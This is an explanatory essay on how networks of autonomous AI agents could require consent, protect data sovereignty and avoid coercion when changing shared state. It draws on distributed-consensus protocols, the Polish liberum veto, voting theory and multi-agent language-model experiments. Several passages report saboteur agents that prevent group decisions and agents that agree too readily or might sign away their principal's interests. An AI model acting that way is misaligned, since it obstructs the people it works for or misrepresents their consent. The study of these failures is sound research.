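# Consent, data sovereignty and non-coercion as rules for changing shared state among autonomous AI agents

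## What the three requirements ask of a network of agents

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions by itself, usually on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) likewise treats people and organisations as principals and agents as their helpers. Agents often work on shared state, meaning data that several agents rely on and at least one of them can change. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) gives code repositories, databases and outside web services as examples, and a payment ledger or delivery timetable would also qualify. A change by one party can affect everyone who relies on the data, so the network needs a rule about whose agreement a change requires. One demanding rule has three requirements: everyone affected must consent, each party must keep control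 of its own data, and nobody may be forced to agree.

Most engineering work on shared state deals with agents accidentally destroying one another's work, a cruder problem than consent. In a test for *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time, and the last write silently erased earlier ones in all 20 trials. *CoAgent* (2026) describes two agents that left a live server cluster in a state that their actions could not have produced if run one after the other, in either order. Mraz and colleagues had coding agents remove an outdated feature from a large program. Running the subtasks in parallel cut the time by about 40 per cent but produced faulty code. A plan that also put conflicting reads and writes in order produced correct code and was still 1.23 times as fast as running everything in sequence. There are good remedies for collisions, then, but none of them establishes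 whether anyone had agreed to the changes.

### Five companies, one timetable and a neighbour

Suppose a bakery, a brewery, a florist, a paint wholesaler and a furniture maker share a warehouse with a single loading bay. Each company has an agent that books its lorries, and all five agents read and write one loading timetable. The first lorry comes at 7 a.m. The bakery's agent proposes to move the bakery's slot from 9 a.m. to 5 a.m., so that bread reaches the shops before they open.

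The brewery loads at seven and would find the yard blocked whenever the bakery overran. The paint wholesaler would gain, because it has long wanted the nine o'clock slot. The florist and the furniture maker load in the afternoon and would hardly notice. A neighbour who sleeps twenty metres from the bay would hear reversing alarms at five but has no agent in the network.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a team of coding agents, whose planner and reviewer serve one common goal, from agents that each pursue their own or their user's interests under shared rules. The five agents are of the second kind. One danger the paper raises for such agents is that those of well-resourced users may monopolise appointment slots, which is similar to the warehouse case.

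### Consent, data sovereignty and freedom from coercion

Consent is an act by which a party permits something that would otherwise infringe its rights. Under Singh's ideal, any party that an action affects adversely, or might, should consent to it. The affected set consists of the parties whose interests a change affects and whose consent a rule therefore requires. A unanimity rule allows the change only if every one of them agrees. In the warehouse, the brewery and the neighbour plainly belong to that set. The paint wholesaler belongs only if gains count as well as losses, and the florist only if the threshold for counting an effect is very low.

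Data sovereignty is a party's recognised authority to decide who may see, use or change its data. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026), a design for federated AI systems, adds collective control over pooled data and the ability to withdraw consent. Withdrawal is the hardest of these to put into practice. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) warns that if a user revokes permission halfway through a delegated task, another agent may carry on as though the permission still stood. Recipients further down the chain may also have stored the data already. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found that even the systems designed with the most attention to governance do not yet trace a revoked authority through every shared and derived copy.

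Coercion means getting agreement by threatening to make the other party worse off than it is entitled to be. Jenkins and colleagues define it more briefly as restricting a person's acceptable alternatives. They distinguish it from persuasion, which appeals openly to someone's judgement, and from manipulation, which covertly undermines it. When companies bargain, entitlement separates coercion from hard bargaining. Suppose the bakery lends the brewery a forklift under a contract that runs to December. Threatening to take the forklift back in June unless the brewery agrees is coercion, but declining to renew the contract in December is hard bargaining. If the brewery withholds its agreement until the bakery pays more, it is a hold-out, but this isn't coercion because the bakery still has everything it was entitled to.

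A network can satisfy any of these requirements while it breaks another:

- All five companies and the neighbour say yes, but the bakery's agent found the right offer by copying the brewery's private order book. The change has everyone's consent, and the brewery has lost control of its data.
- The bakery's agent reads nobody's records and edits only the bakery's own row in the timetable. Data sovereignty is intact. The brewery and the neighbour first learn of the change from a lorry at five in the morning.
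- Four companies vote for the move, the brewery votes against, and the move goes ahead. Nobody made a threat, and an affected party did not consent.
- The brewery signs because of the forklift. Every signature is in place, no private data has moved, and the agreement rests on coercion.

Coercion is worth checking for separately because a ledger stores the yes but not the phone call that produced it. The last case could also be treated as a failure of the first requirement, since Singh lists free will among the criteria for valid consent. The requirements can also conflict. The neighbour cannot judge the proposal without knowing how many lorries will come, but the bakery may regard its delivery volumes as its own business. Somebody has to decide which facts a proposer must disclose.

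Language models write versions of all three rules when asked to legislate for agents. In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), models from six families drafted constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents in 40 sessions. Consent rules appeared in 35 of the sessions. Data sovereignty was one of the 11 themes the clauses covered, and one clause prohibited "coercive code", including prompts that another agent cannot resist. The consent rules mostly protect an agent against changes to itself, such as a forced reset, so they would not help the brewery much. The drafting assemblies also adopted their texts by majority, so a single dissenting vote could not defeat a provision.

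### Unanimity in two-phase commit

Computer networks already have a unanimity rule. An atomic transaction is a change to several parties' data that happens for all of them or for none, and the classic way to carry one out is two-phase commit. Suppose each company keeps its own booking system and the new slot must appear in all five. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe the procedure, which uses one extra process as coordinator:

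1. The bakery's system enters a "prepared" state. This is a promise to carry out the change if everyone else does. It then reports the promise to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends a request to prepare to the other four systems.
3. Each of the four either prepares and reports back, or aborts. The specification lets a system abort without any reason, as long as it has not yet prepared.
4. If the coordinator holds all five promises, it records the decision to commit and tells everyone to make the change. If any promise fails to arrive in time, it tells everyone to abort, and the old timetable stands.

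With N participants, a successful commit takes 3N − 1 messages, or 14 for the warehouse. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) explains that a participant must write its promise to permanent storage before voting yes, so that a crash cannot erase it. The vote is then binding, and *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) calls it immutable. Two-phase commit therefore departs from the fuller idea of data sovereignty, because a party that has promised can no longer withdraw while it waits for the outcome.

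The vote also means less than consent usually does. Gray and Lamport write that, in practice, a system aborts when it learns of a failure that prevents the transaction from committing. A yes vote therefore shows only that the brewery's computer can make the change, not whether the brewery wants it. If a designer connected the vote to the principal's decision, two-phase commit would enforce consent among the five companies. It would still leave out the neighbour, because the basic protocol takes a fixed set of participants, chosen in advance. Their unanimous consent covers everyone affected only if whoever drew up the list included them all.

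### Quorums and the arithmetic of faulty members

Consensus protocols solve a different problem, how to keep copies of the same record identical across several computers, or replicas, even when some of the computers break. If a protocol waited for every replica, one broken replica could block a decision, so these protocols rely on a quorum, a number or share of participants whose agreement is enough to decide.

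The size of the quorum depends on how badly a replica can misbehave. In the worst case, a Byzantine fault, a replica may do anything, including sending contradictory messages to different parties. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, derive the minimum number of replicas, n, needed to tolerate up to f faulty ones. Since f replicas may never reply, the system must be able to proceed on n − f replies. But the silent replicas may be honest and merely slow, in which case the f faulty ones are among those that replied. The honest replies, at least n − 2f of them, must still outnumber the f faulty ones. Hence n − 2f > f, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

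The smallest system that tolerates one faulty replica (f = 1) has four members and a quorum of 2f + 1 = 3. Any two quorums share at least two members. At most one of those two can be faulty, so at least one honest replica belongs to both quorums, and it will not sign two conflicting decisions. *Odontoceti* (2025) gives the general result that any two quorums of 2f + 1 among 3f + 1 nodes overlap in at least f + 1 nodes.

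The warehouse has five members, and three signatures are too few to approve a change safely if one member may be faulty. A faulty bakery agent could tell the florist and the paint wholesaler that the bakery has the five o'clock slot, and tell the brewery and the furniture maker that the slot stays empty. Each version would collect three signatures, and the only agent in both groups would be the faulty one. Two quorums of size q among n members overlap in at least 2q − n members, and this overlap must exceed f, the number of faulty members the network tolerates. For n = 5 and f = 1, q must be at least 4. The network also can't require more than four signatures if it is to keep working with one member down. *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) states the two conditions behind this calculation: any two quorums must share a correct replica, and whichever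 tolerated set of replicas fails, some quorum must contain none of them.

### The participant that does not answer

If the brewery's agent goes silent after the bakery's proposal, other agents can't tell whether it has crashed, is refusing, is still deciding, or is waiting for a manager who is asleep.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no protocol can guarantee a decision in a network that delivers every message eventually but sets no limit on delays, even if at most one process may stop and none sends false messages. They assumed that the processes are deterministic and have no synchronised clocks. The proof first finds a starting position from which both outcomes are possible. It then shows that, from any such position, some order of events delivers the next waiting message and leaves both outcomes possible.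 If this step repeats for ever, the system never decides. Every commit protocol therefore has a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow process can hold up all the others.

Practical systems get around this by adding assumptions about time, usually a deadline. If four of the five systems are enough to approve a change, the warehouse can carry on without the brewery. If all five must agree, a deadline helps less, because it can only turn the brewery's silence into an answer the brewery never gave. If silence counts as no, as in two-phase commit, the existing timetable is safe, but anyone who can cut the brewery's connection can block a proposal. If silence counts as yes, they can cut the connection to get a proposal passed. A coordinator failure is worse, because if the coordinator stops after all five systems have promised to commit, they cannot tell whether it committed or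 aborted, and they stay stuck until someone repairs it. To tolerate F coordinator failures, Gray and Lamport use 2F + 1 coordinators, so that F + 1 are still working, but every participant must still be willing to commit.

Gray and Lamport define a working node as one that responds within a known time limit. *Secret Quorums* (2024) counts failure to respond among the ways a Byzantine node can misbehave. By those standards, a brewery owner who wants until Thursday to decide counts as faulty, but a consent rule has to allow that the owner may be entitled to the delay.

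### Agreement on order is not permission

A quorum normally establishes that a change is valid under the system's rules and where it comes in the sequence. Castro and Liskov's replicas agree on a total order of requests. Access control, which they describe separately, determines whether a client has the right to make a request. They point out that without it, a faulty client could write garbage into a shared file and the replicas would still agree on it.

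The ledger software Hyperledger Fabric uses different machines to endorse transactions and to order them. *Hyperledger Fabric* (2018) explains that each application has an endorsement policy specifying whose signatures a transaction needs, for instance "three out of five" or "(A and B) or C". The endorsing computers run the proposed transaction and sign the result. Other machines, called orderers, then place it in sequence without any information about the application's contents. The warehouse could require endorsement from both the bakery and the brewery for any slot before seven and let a quorum decide the order. But an endorsement mainly attests that a computation gave a certain result, so the policy protects the brewery only if the brewery controls its own endorser and ties the signature to its own decision. Designated administrators can also change the policy so that the brewery's endorsement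 is no longer required.

A change can also be invalid even when every agent has signed it. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) considers AI validators that follow the voting protocol but still approve a change that breaks the application's rules, because they share a model, a prompt or a source of evidence and so make the same mistake. If all five warehouse agents misread the local noise rules in the same way, they will issue a unanimous certificate for a lorry that breaks those rules.

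Some systems use both kinds of agreement. *Scaling Distributed Ledgers and Privacy-Preserving Applications* (Sonnino, 2021) presents a ledger split among groups of computers called shards. The computers in each shard make decisions by Byzantine agreement, and a transaction that touches several shards also needs agreement across all of them. A quorum can therefore keep a record reliable while a stricter rule governs changes that cross shard boundaries. But a shard's agreement comes from the computers that store the data, and the data may belong to someone else.

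### Four questions for each case

A consent rule has to specify who counts as affected. Jenkins and colleagues leave open whose consent should govern effects on bystanders who never dealt with the agent, such as the warehouse neighbour. Leaving the neighbour out is hard to repair afterwards. Mraz and colleagues note that an action on an outside system is visible to others at once and that undoing it takes a second, compensating action, but no such action can restore the neighbour's lost sleep. A rule may also weight each party's voice by its stake, meaning how much it stands to gain or lose on a declared scale, and someone then has to set that scale.

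Consent might be a principal's explicit yes to this particular change, an agent's signature under a general instruction, a clause accepted on joining, or a failure to respond by a deadline. The bakery and the brewery could read the same log and disagree about whether consent was given.

If the brewery refuses a change, the old timetable may stand, or the bakery may come back with a better offer or a threat. The brewery may also have to choose between accepting the change and exit, which means leaving the network. In that case, it matters a great deal whether the brewery can take its bookings and data with it.

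Most networks decide some things by majority. A majority may keep copies of the record consistent, judge whether a change is valid, or amend the rule that says whose consent is needed. If a majority can amend that rule, four companies could keep the unanimity rule for early slots but vote to remove the brewery from the list of those it protects.

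## What unanimity costs: the Polish liberum veto and experiments with language-model agents

One defence against a majority that rewrites the rules is to let every member block any decision. The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, came to work this way in the second half of the seventeenth century. Any deputy could end the session by calling out "Nie pozwalam" ("I do not allow"). This also voided everything the deputies had already passed, because all the acts of one Sejm formed a single whole. The power, known as the liberum veto ("free veto"), rested on the idea that all nobles were equal, so overruling even one region's deputies would wrong the nobles who had sent them. Peasants, like the neighbour of the warehouse, had no vote but lived with the results.

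### How one objection came to end a session

For most of its early history the Sejm had no such rule. *Zgoda wszystkich czy arytmetyka?*, by the historian Choińska-Mika, describes an older practice in which deputies sought general agreement through argument, weighed voices instead of counting them, and could still pass a law over individual protests. Opponents often fell silent so as not to stand in the way. Zielińska's *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej* reports that under Sigismund I (1506–1548), if some provinces kept opposing a law, it bound only those that had accepted it. This solution suits changes that can be divided up, such as a tax that applies in one province and not in the next. It can't settle whether a loading bay is free or occupied at five in the morning, because the bay can't be both.

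The precedent for the veto came from a dispute over how long the Sejm could sit. The law limited a Sejm to six weeks, but deputies regularly broke it by voting for extensions. On 9 March 1652 Władysław Siciński, a deputy from Upytė in Lithuania, protested against a further extension and left. The other deputies took little notice until another protest, by one of their number, reminded them of his. The marshal, who chaired the lower house, then suspended business and sent people to look for Siciński, hoping he would withdraw his protest. They did not find him, and after almost two days the marshal closed the Sejm, which had passed nothing.

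Choińska-Mika thinks Siciński's conduct was defensible, because anyone could have challenged acts passed during an unlawful extension of the session. Lewandowska-Malec (2025), in *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto. Chluba czy przekleństwo?*, blames the marshal for honouring Siciński's objection after he had left the room. Colleagues can persuade an objector who stays, or offer him something, but they can't negotiate with one who has walked out. The marshal faced the same problem as a computer network with a participant that has stopped responding, and he treated Siciński's absence as a continuing objection.

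Later practice made this worse. From 1666 the marshal had to suspend business whenever a deputy objected, and the legal term kept running while everyone waited for the objector to relent. In 1669 deputies for the first time broke a Sejm before its term was up. In 1688 one collapsed before it had elected a marshal. Zielińska's counts show the trend:

| Reign | Sejms called | Sejms broken |
|---|---|---|
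| Sigismund III (1587–1632) | 37 | 6 |
| Władysław IV (1632–1648) | 15 | 3 |
| John Casimir (1648–1668) | 20 | 7 |
| Michael (1669–1673) | 6 | 4 |
| John III Sobieski (1674–1696) | 12 | 6 |

In the first half of the century an objector still needed many supporters, so the early failures were not the work of one person acting alone. Under Augustus II (1697–1733) only 8 of 18 sessions passed laws, and under Augustus III (1733–1763) only one did. Of about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed nothing. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the liberum veto, which leaves 21 with other causes.

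### The price of one deputy

The veto let outsiders obstruct the Sejm cheaply. In years when it met, Russia spent about 20,000 roubles on corrupting Polish politicians, plus gifts of furs and jewels, according to Kosińska's *Liberum veto jako narzędzie wpływu obcych mocarstw na sprawy Rzeczypospolitej*. Prussia contributed money and helped conceal Russia's involvement. The pretexts could be trivial, such as the 1746 quarrel over bringing candles into the chamber. But Russia's first known attempt at bribery, in 1718, failed because the king and the deputies held together, and further attempts failed in 1724 and 1726. Poles also broke up sessions for their own ends, as the Familia did in 1754. This party of magnates usually supported reform but had lost the king's favour.

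The nobles had tolerated the veto partly because they feared that the king would buy a majority. As Zielińska explains, he filled the offices of state and could use them as bribes, so a lone objector might be the last honest man in the chamber. The fear was reasonable, and unanimity made it harder for a king to push through a bad law, because he had to buy or silence every deputy instead of half of them. But it also meant that anyone could stop a good law by bribing a single deputy, and the Commonwealth's neighbours wanted changes blocked.

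Nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn league for a stated purpose, because a Sejm that met under confederation rules decided by majority. In the 1760s reformers used the gap between two reigns to curb the veto and introduce majority voting on most economic and tax matters. Russia then forced the Commonwealth to accept a treaty that restored the veto. Five years later, in 1773, the deputy Tadeusz Reytan tried to stop the Sejm from forming the confederation that was to approve the first partition of the country. Kosińska calls this perhaps the only veto that ever matched the ideal of one virtuous man among the bribed and the frightened. Russia, which had made itself the veto's guardian, demanded that the chamber ignore him and threatened to abolish the state altogether.

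A confederated Sejm abolished the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791 and made majority rule permanent. Majority rule did not protect deputies from coercion any more than the veto had. In 1793 another confederated Sejm, meeting at Grodno under Russian and Prussian pressure, ratified the second partition.

### What its defenders say

The veto is usually blamed for ruining the country. Kosińska describes a state that by the Seven Years' War (1756–1763) had no tax revenue, army or allies, and that its neighbours' troops used as a stopping place. Roháč (2008), in *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic*, argues that unanimity secured religious freedom and domestic peace in a deeply divided country while much of Europe was fighting over religion. He concedes that unanimity did not suit defence, especially in an emergency, but doubts that the veto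 alone brought the state down.

His distinction between religion and defence seems to be the most useful point in the debate. Nobles who could not agree on religion each went on worshipping as before, which most of them could live with, but when they could not agree on defence, the country had no army. The harm a veto does therefore depends on how bad things are when no decision is made. Much of the religious peace predates 1652, though, so it is better evidence for the older search for agreement than for the right of one deputy to break up a session.

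Other defences of the veto rest on its origins. ldkistorija.lt's *Liberum veto* notes that, until the mid-seventeenth century, individual objections made majorities reconsider and take the provinces' interests into account. The dissertation *The Curious evolution of the "liberum veto"* (2012) finds that nobles first embraced the veto in the 1660s to oppose a king whose reforms they thought illegal, and that their opponents soon copied the tactic for selfish ends. Lewandowska-Malec likewise considers the nobles' fear of royal power well founded.

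An episode from 1661 shows how hard it is to tell a noble use of the veto from a selfish one. Prince Bogusław Radziwiłł arrived near the end of a Sejm that had already agreed on a measure against the Arians, a Protestant minority. He threatened to break up the session unless the deputies dropped the measure. They dropped it, and he let them go on to pass 143 acts. Radziwiłł was protecting a minority that had no other defender in that chamber, but his threat put all those unrelated acts at risk. A veto that applied only to the measure in question would have protected the Arians just as well.

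### The arithmetic of everybody agreeing

Even without bribery or stubbornness, unanimity becomes less likely as the number of parties grows. If each of n parties independently agrees to a proposal with probability p, they all agree with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, five parties all agree 77 per cent of the time, 20 parties 36 per cent, and 50 parties 8 per cent. For 50 parties to reach unanimity even half the time, each would have to agree with probability 0.986.

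Relaxing unanimity slightly makes success much more likely. Requiring 19 of 20 signatures instead of all 20 raises the chance of success from 36 to 74 per cent. Requiring 45 of 50 instead of all 50 raises it from 8 to 96 per cent.

Independence is a strong assumption. Deputies who took orders from the same magnate objected together, and companies in the same trade will often have the same reasons to agree or refuse. This correlation makes unanimity more likely than the formula implies. More importantly, the formula leaves out bargaining, which may turn a no into a yes.

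### Side payments and hold-outs

In 1896, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell used bargaining of this kind to argue for near-unanimity. He wanted parliaments to vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it. If a project is worth more than it costs, there must be some way of dividing the bill that leaves everyone better off, and everyone can vote for that version. If nobody can find such a division, the project probably isn't worth having. Because one stubborn member could still block a good project, Wicksell settled for a very large majority, such as five-sixths.

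In the warehouse, suppose the early slot is worth £1,000 a month to the bakery and costs the brewery £300. If the bakery pays the brewery any amount between those two sums, both are better off. The best argument for requiring consent is that the bakery then has to find out the brewery's actual loss and cover it, whereas under majority rule it could ignore the brewery.

But the florist's signature is just as necessary as the brewery's, although the florist loses nothing, and each additional signatory is another possible hold-out. If the brewery asks for £400 and the other three companies ask for £250 each, the total is £1,150 and the bakery gives up. None of these demands is outrageous, but together they destroy a deal worth £700 a month to the group.

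Requiring only near-unanimity, with four signatures instead of five, would weaken the hold-outs, because the bakery could play the florist off against the furniture maker. But it would also let the bakery leave out the company that is most expensive to satisfy, which is likely to be the brewery, the only one with a real loss. A network could try to distinguish hold-outs from companies with real losses by asking for evidence of loss, but then somebody must judge the evidence.

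A veto also favours whoever gains from the existing arrangement. If the bakery already held the five o'clock slot because it happened to move in first, unanimity would let it keep the slot for ever or charge the brewery for giving it up. Unanimity can therefore protect the brewery or leave it open to exploitation, depending on the starting position. Whoever adopts unanimity for a network has to consider first whether that position deserves protection.

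### Buchanan and Tullock's two costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned these considerations into a general theory in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter on unanimity, available as Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, argues that the best voting rule for a person is the one with the lowest sum of expected external costs and decision costs. External costs are what a person expects to lose through decisions that others make against their wishes. They fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero at unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more people must agree, and most steeply near unanimity, when each remaining party knows that the others cannot proceed without it.

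Suppose a hostile change would cost the brewery either £1,000 or £4,000, and every group of the required size is equally likely to push a change through. If three signatures are required, the brewery is outside the group two times in five, so its external cost is £400 or £1,600.

| Signatures required | Decision cost | Total if a hostile change costs £1,000 | Total if it costs £4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
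| 3 of 5 | £100 | £500 | £1,700 |
| 4 of 5 | £180 | £380 | £980 |
| 5 of 5 | £500 | £500 | £500 |

The brewery should require four signatures at the lower stake and all five at the higher one. A simple majority has no special standing among the possible rules in this theory. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want rules close to unanimity for decisions that could override their property or other basic rights, and looser ones for routine business. They also thought people could agree unanimously on a constitution that lets majorities make the routine decisions.

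### When majority rule is best, and for whom

Other assumptions do favor majority rule. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae concluded that someone who did not know what proposals would come up would get the outcome they wanted most often under majority rule. Michael Taylor proved the general result the same year.

The proof rests on whether a party would benefit from raising the number of yes votes required from k to k + 1. Suppose n parties vote independently, each favouring a proposal with probability p. Raising the requirement helps the party when it is opposed and exactly k of the others are in favour, because the unwanted change now fails. It hurts the party when it and exactly k − 1 others are in favour, because a change it wanted now fails. The first case is (n − k)/k times as likely as the second, whatever the value of p, so raising the requirement helps as long as k is below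 n/2 and hurts once k is above it.

If five companies vote on a change and each is as likely to vote yes as no, a rule requiring three yes votes gives a company the outcome it prefers 69 per cent of the time. This falls to 62.5 per cent when four votes are required and 53 per cent when all five are. Under unanimity, a company can block every change it opposes, but nearly all the changes it wants fail.

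The theorem assumes that the parties vote independently and are all equally likely to favour a proposal. It also treats an unwanted change and the loss of a wanted one as equally bad, which they are not for the brewery. If an unwanted change does a party harm a and the loss of a wanted change does it harm b, the same comparison shows that the party should prefer a higher requirement until the share k/n reaches a/(a + b). That share is one half when the harms are equal, as Rae and Taylor found. If an unwanted change does ten times as much harm, it is 91 per cent, which means all five signatures in the warehouse and 19 in a network of 20.

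The florist has little at stake and would still prefer a rule of three, so no single number suits both. Suppose a change gains four companies £50 each and costs the brewery £400. A majority would pass it, leaving the group £200 poorer. Unanimity would stop it, but would also give the florist a veto, which it could use only to hold out for concessions. The brewery needs a right to refuse changes that would hurt it badly, which means deciding for each change which companies are affected, instead of setting one threshold for everybody.

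Independence from one vote to the next is also doubtful. A religious minority in the Sejm was outnumbered on the same question every time, so majority rule would not have evened out its losses over the years.

### Language-model agents that vote or agree

Designers of multi-agent systems already use unanimity, mostly to get better answers. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reports that in 20.6 per cent of cases the agents deliberate until they all give the same answer. Experiments on these systems can show how language models behave under different voting rules, although the agents have no property or timetable of their own to protect.

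Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven rules and changed nothing else. Three agents, all running the same Llama 3 model with different expert roles, discussed a question for up to five turns. Under the three consensus rules they worked on a shared answer until more than half, more than 66 per cent or all of them agreed. Under the four voting rules they chose among several answers by single votes, rankings, points or unlimited approvals. These are the scores for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, with approval voting left out of the voting average:

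| Test | Voting, average | Majority consensus | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.7 | 32.3 | 30.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 58.6 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 27.8 | 28.2 |

Consensus did somewhat better on knowledge, while voting did much better on two of the three reasoning tests. Much of the largest gap, on the murder mysteries, came from the small model's failure to follow its instructions under the consensus rules. The 70-billion-parameter model followed them, and the gap did not reappear.

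For a consent rule, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Requiring agreement from all three agents instead of a majority changed no score by more than 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. The agents usually agreed almost at once, needing 1.42 rounds on average under the consensus rules. The voting rules took 3.38 rounds, but voting could not begin until the third turn, so that average is a poor measure of voting speed. Requiring unanimity had almost no downside, apparently because agents rarely held out.

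A much simpler task gave the opposite result. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer it. In every round the agents announced a number with a justification and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run succeeded only if all the honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

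In 600 runs without a saboteur, the agents succeeded 41.6 per cent of the time. Most failures were timeouts, as with a Sejm whose term runs out. Success fell from 46.6 per cent with 4 agents to 33.3 per cent with 16, whereas the formula pⁿ, which assumes the agents are independent, would predict a fall to about 5 per cent. The agents read one another's messages and adjust, so their failures are not independent, and the averages also mix a stronger model with a weaker one.

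Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent, so these rates should not be assumed to hold for more capable models. With no saboteurs present, the larger model succeeded in 59.1 per cent of runs when the instructions mentioned that there might be saboteurs, and in 75.4 per cent when they did not. In a separate test, a single saboteur among eight honest agents made the success rate collapse. Saboteurs rarely got a wrong number adopted and mostly prevented any decision, as the deputies in Russian pay had done.

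Ordinary software can repair much of this. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) confirms that prompted agents can fail to agree even when there are few enough saboteurs for classical methods to guarantee agreement (n ≥ 3f + 1). It then adds a classical filter that discards extreme values before each agent updates its own. This restores agreement when every agent can message every other. The filter works well for a thermostat setting or a meeting time that nobody feels strongly about. When the parties do care about the outcome, the extreme value may be the brewery's honest report of a large loss, and the filter would discard it.

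### Whether a model's yes is consent

Members of the Sejm could refuse too easily, whereas language models may agree too easily. Kaesberg and colleagues studied groups of agents that used approval voting, in which an agent may endorse as many answers as it likes. The groups reached no decision in 59 per cent of cases because the agents tended to approve everything, which produced ties. In ordinary discussions, agents often refined the first agent's answer instead of offering their own.

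The agents could object. When the researchers planted a wrong final answer, agents challenged it 75 per cent of the time, and they challenged irrelevant answers 99 per cent of the time. But agents that had read the preceding discussion challenged the group's real answer less often than agents that saw only the answer. On StrategyQA the challenge rate dropped by 60 per cent. Some of that drop may be reasonable, since a discussion can contain good arguments. However, the challenges did not improve the answers in either condition, so there is no sign that reading the discussion helped agents judge which objections were worth making.

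The stalemates in the number game show a failure to coordinate, not firmness. The honest agents had nothing to defend. Their designer had instructed them to look at what most others were proposing and to help the group converge, so an agent that did converge was following its instructions.

Neither experiment tests consent, because nobody's rights depend on the answer to a murder mystery or on the choice between 17 and 23. In a better test, the experimenter would tell the brewery's agent that the early slot costs the brewery £300 a month and that the brewery will accept no less in compensation. The other four agents would then argue with it for several rounds, and the experimenter would count how often it signed for less. Each time it did, the record would show unanimous agreement even though the brewery had not consented.

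For a different purpose, Kaesberg and colleagues made every agent draft its own answer before reading anyone else's, and accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 per cent on average. As a simple precaution, a network could adapt this method by collecting each agent's private yes or no before discussion starts. If the brewery's agent starts with a no and ends with a yes, the network should record what the agent received in between. If it received nothing, the brewery's owner should confirm the change before it takes effect.

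## Consent between two agents: a formal model and a protocol

A record of consent is of little use unless the network can determine what the consent covers and whether it is valid. Singh surveyed the subject in 2022 and found that AI systems could record that someone had agreed, but could not represent the terms of the agreement or reason about them.

Much of this habit comes from a privacy doctrine of the 1960s called notice and choice. Under this doctrine, a company tells people what it will do with their information and asks them to accept. This is easy to build, but people can seldom negotiate the terms or predict how the company will later combine and share what it collects.

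Singh proposes nine criteria for valid consent and, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, sorts them into objective, subjective and practical ones. He does not say which criteria software could check, so the last column is a rough assessment.

| Criterion | What it requires | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The consenter communicates the consent | Fully, from a signed message |
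| Free will | Nobody coerces the consenter | Only threats that pass through the network |
| Truth | The consenter's beliefs are true and complete | Which facts the proposer disclosed |
| Capacity | The consenter is mentally fit | Very little |
| Cognition | The consenter believes and intends what the consent expresses | Whether the consenter can restate the terms |
| Attention | The consenter thinks about the decision | Time spent on the page, which is weak evidence |
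| Statutes | The consenter meets legal conditions, such as age | Usually, from official records |
| Power | The other party does not dominate the consenter | Debts and contracts on file |
| Honesty | The other party does not mislead the consenter | Some false statements, usually afterwards |

Only visibility and the statutory conditions suit an ordinary automatic check. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of Singh's paper, notes that an agent cannot determine some of the other conditions from a sensor or a direct question, and would need a long conversation with the user. Even that may fail, since a brewery owner who is afraid of losing the forklift may also be afraid to say so.

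*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) makes a similar point about voting records. A recorded authorisation does not show that the consent was informed, competent, uncoerced or revocable. An institution can manipulate the agenda before a vote, and a language model can shape the available answers before asking for a preference.

Singh also explains why consent can't be purely a state of mind or purely a message. A private thought gives nobody else permission, but if only the message counted, a yes sent by mistake would be real consent. Suppose the brewery's agent sends a yes to the wrong proposal and the bakery acts on it. Following the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, Singh distinguishes wrongdoing from culpability. The bakery has wronged the brewery, because the brewery never agreed, but it is not culpable, because it reasonably believed that the brewery had. A good log can provide strong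 evidence of what the bakery had reason to believe, but much weaker evidence of what the brewery wanted.

### A consent record with five parts

In *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025) represent consent in a form an agent can inspect. In their model, each party has sovereignty over certain resources, and norms forbid other parties to use them. Consent is an act that removes the consequences of infringing such a norm, for a stated purpose and on stated conditions. For example, a homeowner who lets guests into the garden for a party removes the consequences of trespassing only for those guests and that occasion.

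The record of one consent is a tuple, ⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩:

- G is the giver, who has sovereignty over the resource.
- R is the receiver, who wants to use it.
- N is the set of norms that the two have agreed on.
- g is the goal that the receiver has stated.
- t is the action for which the receiver needs consent. It consists of an effect, p, and a resource, r.

If any of these changes, the result is a new consent. This stops the receiver from lending its permission to another agent or using it for another purpose.

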